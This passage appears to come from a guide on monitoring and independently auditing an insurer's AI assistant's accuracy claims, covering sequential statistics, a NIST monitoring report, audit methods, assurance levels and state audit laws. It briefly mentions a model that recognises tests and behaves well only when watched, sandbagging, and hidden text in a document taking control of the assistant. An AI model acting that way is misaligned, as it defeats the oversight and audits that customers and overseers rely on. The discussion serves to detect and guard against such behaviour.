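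If the error rate is 5.5% from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 630 graded answers on average. At 100 a week, that takes about six weeks, during which customers receive nearly 3,000 more wrong answers than at the old rate. Grading more answers each week would shorten the delay.

A confidence sequence extends this idea to every possible error rate. The insurer bets against each rate separately and keeps the rates against which it hasn't yet reached $20. These form a range that it can update after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that the true rate stays inside the range at every update. An ordinary 95% interval gives that assurance only for a sample size chosen in advance.

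A confidence sequence gives a wider range than an ordinary interval. For 965 correct answers out of 1,000, one common kind puts accuracy between about 93.8% and 98.3%, compared with 95.2% to 97.5% for the ordinary interval. The wider range wouldn't support a claim of "at least 95%". The insurer can use a fixed quarterly sample for the figure it publishes and a sequential method to watch for problems in between.

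A long period of good performance can delay the alarm. After 1,000 answers at the old error rate, the original dollar would typically have shrunk to about a cent, and the insurer would need well over 1,000 answers at the new rate to reach $20. The insurer can avoid this delay by starting a new bet each quarter and raising the alarm at $80, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm over four quarters at 5%. The guarantee still requires a random sample without clusters of related errors.

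### What NIST found

These calculations don't tell a deployer what to monitor or how often. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, known as AI 800-4, collects what practitioners and researchers think about both. In April and May 2025, its authors held three workshops, two small ones with 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 people. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and passages from the papers by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring:

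| Category | What the insurer might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about cover are still correct |
| Operations | Whether the document service responds, and how often it times out |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the answers and know when to ask staff |
| Security | Whether hidden text in a repair estimate can control the assistant |
| Compliance | Whether the assistant follows the rules for selling insurance |
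| Large-scale impacts | Whether its advice leaves many households with too little cover |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people interact with these systems.

For functionality, workshop participants had trouble detecting drift, setting a baseline and deciding how large a deviation should trigger action. Operational logs are often scattered across systems, so the insurer might have to combine its own records with those of its document supplier to explain a fall in accuracy. Participants also lacked trusted monitoring standards and clear ways to share incident information. Some pointed out that companies have little incentive to report problems, and that monitoring costs money and needs scarce experts.

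The report records what these people found difficult. It doesn't measure how often deployed systems drift or compare methods for detecting drift. The hosts worked from notes because they didn't record the workshops, and the two small ones were by invitation only. NIST's March 2026 summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. Rao and colleagues also leave open what should trigger a new evaluation.

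### Rules for retiring a claim

The insurer therefore has to write its own rules, and should do so before it sees a bad result that it might want to explain away. The rules below are a judgement based on the evidence above.

Every claim should have an expiry date. The insurer could remove each figure three months after its evidence period ends, so it would take down the autumn result on 31 March unless a newer one had replaced it.

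Some events should lead to a new test before that date:

| Event | What the insurer does about claim A |
|---|---|
| It switches to a new model | Removes the figure at launch and restores one only after grading live answers |
| It changes instructions, tools or filters | Labels the figure as belonging to the earlier release and grades a sample from the new one |
| The policy wording changes | Removes the figure until staff have graded answers against the new wording |
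| The mix of questions changes | Recalculates the average, then grades new answers on the subjects that grew |
| Probe prompts detect a change | Grades at least 610 new answers |
| The provider reports a fault | Grades answers from the affected dates separately |
| The running total reaches the alarm level | Removes the figure while it looks for the cause |

An alarm from the running total indicates that accuracy has fallen below 96.5%. Claim A could still be true, because the published figure is only "at least 95%". Still, removing the figure for a few weeks would harm the insurer far less than a false figure could harm a customer.

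Claim B, the count of opened documents, needs no new sample, because software checks it every time. The insurer should instead test the counter after each change to the document service, for example with a file of 12 documents, one of them damaged. If the screen still shows "12 of 12", the insurer should turn the message off.

The claim about dangerous advice needs the strictest rule. It applies only to release 5.1, so the insurer should remove it when release 5.2 goes live. A single failure can also invalidate it. Suppose a customer complains in February about a conversation from November, and the conversation contains dangerous advice that the reviewers missed. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, the chance of finding at most one failure in the 30,000 conversations would be about 3.7% at the lowest catch rate the insurer allowed for. Adding the 2.5% it allowed for the chance that the catch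 rate was lower still gives 6.2%, which is over the 5% limit. The insurer should remove the claim the same day and then investigate.

A claim that was wrong from the start needs correction, which is different from expiry. Suppose the insurer discovers in February that its graders misread a clause and that the true autumn figure was 94%. It should publish the corrected figure with the date and the reason, and keep the old one visible so that people who relied on it can learn that it was wrong. It should also search its logs for customers who received the wrong answer about that clause and write to them, because a correction on a web page won't reach someone who has already decided not to buy flood cover.

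To withdraw a claim, the insurer has to remove every copy of it. The 95% figure may also appear in advertisements, the app store, call-centre scripts and the assistant's own instructions, and if it stays in the instructions, the assistant will keep repeating it to customers. The insurer should list these places alongside each claim and give someone outside the product team the authority to remove the claim from all of them.

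## How an outside auditor checks a claim

The insurer itself drew the sample behind the "at least 95%" figure, and its employees graded the answers. A customer who doubts the figure can't repeat their work, because she can't read other people's conversations. An outside auditor can repeat it if the insurer provides access to those conversations.

### From the screen to the logs

The auditor first opens the app from an ordinary customer account and records the claim as customers see it. Suppose the screen shows "My answers are at least 95% accurate", with a link to the full wording. The short version omits "about your policy", so customers may apply the figure to advice about a wet ceiling, which nobody graded for accuracy. The auditor should report the omission even if the figure is correct.

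Next, the auditor fixes the scope in writing: release 5.1, October to December, answers about cover, and the rule for what counts as an error. Without an agreed definition, two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly predicted reoffending for different racial groups, and concluded that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair under a different definition, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group. A later analysis confirmed both claims, each under its own definition.

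The company shouldn't choose the definition alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for the companies that build the most capable models, with auditors free to set their own metrics and criteria. Here the auditor accepts the insurer's definition of "accurate" as agreeing with the policy wording, because customers would probably understand the word that way.

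The auditor then checks the evidence behind the number. The insurer hands over the 1,000 answers, every employee's verdict, the dated grading rule and the program that drew the sample. The auditor reruns the program with the same random seed (the number that starts the draw), which should select the same 1,000 answers. The auditor also asks whether staff graded several samples that quarter and published only the best result.

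Even a random sample can mislead if the log is incomplete, so the auditor has to check the log against records the insurer's product team doesn't control. Suppose the log contains 900,000 messages and the model provider billed the insurer for 904,000. The insurer says the other 4,000 were failed replies that had to be generated again, and the auditor confirms this from the error records. The auditor also confirms that the assistant can't falsify the log.

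The auditor can also plant conversations to test whether the log is complete. Between October and December, its staff hold 150 conversations from customer accounts that nobody at the insurer knows are the auditor's, and later find all 150 in the log. By the 3/n rule, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of conversations are missing, provided that the planted ones were as likely to go missing as the rest.

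Planting works only if the insurer hires the auditor before the quarter begins. An auditor who arrives in January can instead collect complaints that customers sent to an outside body, such as an ombudsman, and check whether the log contains the conversations they complained about, since an insurer would have most reason to delete those.

### Rechecking the answers

The auditor draws 200 answers at random from the 965 that the insurer's employees labelled correct. It adds all 35 that they labelled wrong, because rechecking only the "correct" answers could lower the figure but never raise it. It also draws a fresh sample of 300 answers about cover from the whole log. The auditor's own policy experts grade all 535 in random order, without seeing the earlier verdicts. At ten minutes an answer, the grading takes about 90 hours.

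They agree that the 35 answers were wrong, but they also find errors in 4 of the 200, or 2%. If 2% of all 965 are wrong, about 946 of the original 1,000 answers are correct, so the estimate falls from 96.5% to about 94.6%.

| Evidence | Estimated accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's labels, 1,000 answers | 96.5% | 95.2% to 97.5% |
| The same answers after the recheck | 94.6% | 91.9% to 96.4% |
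| The auditor's fresh sample, 284 of 300 correct | 94.7% | 91.5% to 96.7% |
| The last two combined | 94.6% | 92.7% to 96.0% |

The auditor's interval is wider than the insurer's because the auditor rechecked only a fifth of the "correct" labels. The insurer's was narrower only because the insurer assumed every label was right.

The evidence no longer supports the claim of "at least 95%", since every interval after the recheck extends below 95%. Even two wrong labels among the 965 would have moved the lower end of the original interval below 95%.

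The fresh sample matters even though it gives almost the same estimate, because relabelling the insurer's 1,000 answers can't show whether they were a random sample. If the fresh sample had given an estimate of 85%, the auditor would have suspected that the insurer's answers weren't randomly chosen.

Suppose three of the four errors concern the clause about empty houses. The insurer's employees may have learned the same misreading in a training course, in which case their agreement with each other was not evidence that they were right. This finding may be more useful to the insurer than the new percentage, because the insurer can correct the course and search the logs for other answers about that clause.

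The auditor may have misread the policy, so the insurer needs a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. If the insurer successfully disputes one of the four errors, the estimate from the recheck rises to just over 95%, but its interval still extends well below 95%. The two sides should agree before the grading on who will settle such disputes.

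### Testing what customers get

The auditor now has to establish that customers were using release 5.1. During the quarter, the auditor's staff send the same 100 questions through ordinary customer accounts and to the insurer's test copy of release 5.1. If the live assistant gets 80 right and the test copy gets 95, customers have been using something else, or the live document service is failing.

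The auditor uses ordinary accounts because a company that recognised the auditor could give it better service. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an official test. A hundred questions will reveal only a large difference, so the auditor also uses the statistical comparisons of repeated replies described earlier, or attestation if the provider offers it.

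For claim B, the count of opened documents, the auditor repeats the insurer's own test with a damaged document.

The claim about dangerous advice is much harder to check. If the auditor's safety specialists read 1,000 of the 30,000 hazard conversations and find nothing, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and that upper bound is 15 times the published limit of 1 in 5,000. The auditor learns more by repeating the insurer's test of its reviewers with hidden examples of dangerous advice that the auditor wrote. It should also search customers' messages for "rotten eggs" in the conversations that the insurer's software classed as harmless.

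### Stating an opinion with its limits

The auditor's opinion on claim A might read:

"We examined the statement that at least 95% of release 5.1's answers about cover were correct from 1 October to 31 December 2026. The evidence does not support it. We estimate that 94.6% were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 96%, so the true figure may still be 95% or higher. If the insurer's log is complete, the evidence supports 'at least 92%', but we can't rule out that up to 2% of conversations are missing from it. We did not examine later releases or how the provider built the model. The insurer paid us a fixed fee agreed before we began."

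*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* proposes treating an audit as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. Here the limit is 95% accuracy, and an auditor with no prior view would put the chance that the system was below it at roughly two in three. The paper also calls for updating this estimate continuously, since systems and customers change, but it sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a working method.

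Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the insurer, the opinion should lapse with release 5.1.

### The people with the best data

The auditor could do all this only because the insurer cooperated. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that the company that runs a system usually has the most complete records of exposure and failures, but also has an interest in the result. For example, only Waymo had the full mileage figures for its comparison of crash rates. The paper doesn't dismiss such studies, but it recommends that operators disclose their definitions and assumptions and that outsiders replicate the work where they can.

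Auditors can work from outside the company, under its supervision, or embedded in it:

| Arrangement | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through the public service | What customers are told, and how the assistant answers the auditor's own questions | How often real customers get wrong answers |
| Supervised access to logs | The error rate in recorded conversations, and whether the company's labels are right | Whether records are missing, and what happens after the auditor leaves |
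| Embedded evaluators | How staff make decisions, and whether they discard unfavourable results | Whether anyone is hiding records from the evaluators, and whether they remain independent |

A researcher can disprove some claims from outside without the insurer's permission. If the screen shows "12 of 12" for a file that contains a damaged document, claim B is false. But she can't estimate the accuracy of 300,000 answers to customers without seeing their questions, and public collections of chats are a poor substitute for those questions.

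Supervised access suits the insurer's accuracy claim best, because the auditor needs the conversations for only a few weeks. The auditor can read them at the insurer's offices, on computers that don't allow copying. The auditor must choose the sample, and the insurer shouldn't be able to watch the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments that protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

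An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months or years, could notice that staff had graded a sample, disliked the result and drawn another. An auditor who later reads the final file might miss this. But an evaluator who shares an office with the product team may come to see its problems the way the team does. Rotating evaluators and having them report to someone outside the company would reduce this risk.

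### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can both find "no evidence of a problem" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them:

| Level | Typical duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
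| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the areas sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training of models | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

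At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model it examined is the one in use. At AAL-3, it has the authority to examine any part of the company. AAL-4 adds measures borrowed from arms control, such as unannounced inspections and several audit teams working separately.

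Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain if companies had to buy more audits, though this doesn't make the levels less useful.

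The levels describe audits of whole companies that build models. The insurer's audit is far smaller, but its methods are closest to AAL-2, because the auditor regraded answers and tested the live assistant itself. A reader of any audit report can ask which facts the auditor checked and which it accepted from the company.

### Should evidence from inside the model decide?

An auditor with enough access could also examine the model's internal workings. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such evidence is valuable, but argues that it shouldn't be the deciding condition for deployment. Some people disagree and think that a model shouldn't be used in sensitive fields such as medicine or criminal justice until its developers can explain how it reaches its answers.

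They first argue that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use, and a general explanation of how the model works doesn't show that that use is safe.

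The second argument is that societies already trust experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital relies on a surgeon's exams, supervised practice, monitoring of her results, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. The comparison is imperfect because a provider can replace a model overnight, while a surgeon's skills rarely change that fast. Monitoring and revocation therefore matter more for models, which fits what Konrad and colleagues propose.

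In one clinical experiment, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's outputs reflected it. This means a model can contain information about a danger without its outputs warning the patient.

The most serious objection is that a model that can recognise tests might behave well whenever an auditor is watching, and its answers alone wouldn't reveal this. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but reply that the 53-point gap shows that understanding a model isn't the same as controlling it.

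This reply is only partly convincing. An auditor who finds signs of deception can withhold approval without repairing the model, so detection is useful even without control. For a highly capable model that could do great damage, clear internal evidence of deception should be enough to stop deployment. But an auditor shouldn't approve such a model just because no evidence was found, since current methods could miss it.

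Brundage and colleagues also treat internal evidence as useful but not decisive. At AAL-2, they propose that auditors examine a model's internals for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

The insurer rents its model and can't inspect the model's internals. But the auditor can compare the model's answers with the policy wording, so evidence from the internals would add little to a check of claim A.

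Konrad and colleagues would require six things of a deployment instead of an internal explanation: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and rules for withdrawal. A deployment gets 1 or 0 for each, and its overall score is the lowest of the six. Suppose the insurer meets five, but a customer wrongly told that her leak isn't covered has no way to get a person to review the answer. The average is 0.83, but the overall score is 0, so the deployment would not be authorised in a high-stakes field.

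This rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues rate existing oversight in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and find at least one weak component in each. In medicine, the weak component is monitoring. One review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found a prospective plan to study performance after release for only 62 of them. Applied strictly, the rule would block most of those devices. Konrad and colleagues present their ratings as a diagnosis, and haven't tested whether deployments that pass the rule cause less harm.

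### What the law requires and offers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require developers of the most capable models to undergo independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws for these developers but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

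The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. A company qualifies if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

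The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements for managing catastrophic risk, which include following its own published safety framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor's report describes any material deviations, its methods and its conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the report and a copy with appropriate redactions.

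The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Bad advice about one gas leak falls far below this threshold. Even if the insurer's provider passes its audit, that is no evidence for the insurer's own claims.

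California's approach is voluntary. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive). SB 813 takes effect on 1 January (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (bill text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

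SB 813 covers AI systems as well as models, so a deployer such as the insurer could hire one of these organisations. Hiring one is voluntary, and designation doesn't mean the state endorses any system the organisation has assessed. The law defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a system needs to comply with state law, which is a different task from checking an advertised accuracy figure.

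The federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and an insurer that rents a model from one of the six has made no commitment under it.

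Some narrower rules apply to deployers. New York City bans employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit and a public summary of its results. Konrad and colleagues note that the law gives rejected applicants no meaningful way to appeal and doesn't require employers to stop using a tool if the audit finds a disparity. No rule described here requires an ordinary deployer like the insurer to have its accuracy claims audited.

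### Payment, competence and liability

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. Illinois and California allow this but prohibit fees that depend on the result. Illinois also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Even under these rules, an auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues would require companies to disclose their financial relationships with auditors, and would make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The insurer can reduce the problem on its own by having its board choose the auditor, fixing the fee for three years, and committing in advance to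 publish the opinion whatever its conclusion.

The audit of claim A needs people who can interpret a home insurance policy, calculate an interval and test software. Few firms will have all three, so the lead auditor may have to hire specialists while remaining responsible for the result. Illinois requires demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the most capable models, but that experience would help little in interpreting the policy's clause about empty houses.

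Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. In California, the agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending a verification organisation's designation, taking into account conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in its reports. The Illinois Act sets penalties for developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It sets none for a careless auditor, though other laws or the contract might make one liable.

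Paying for an audit doesn't transfer the insurer's responsibility to the auditor. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law has no such presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

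An audit can also be used against the company that paid for it. If the insurer receives the auditor's opinion on claim A in February and still shows "at least 95%" in March, a customer who relied on the figure could use the opinion to argue that the insurer knew its evidence was inadequate.
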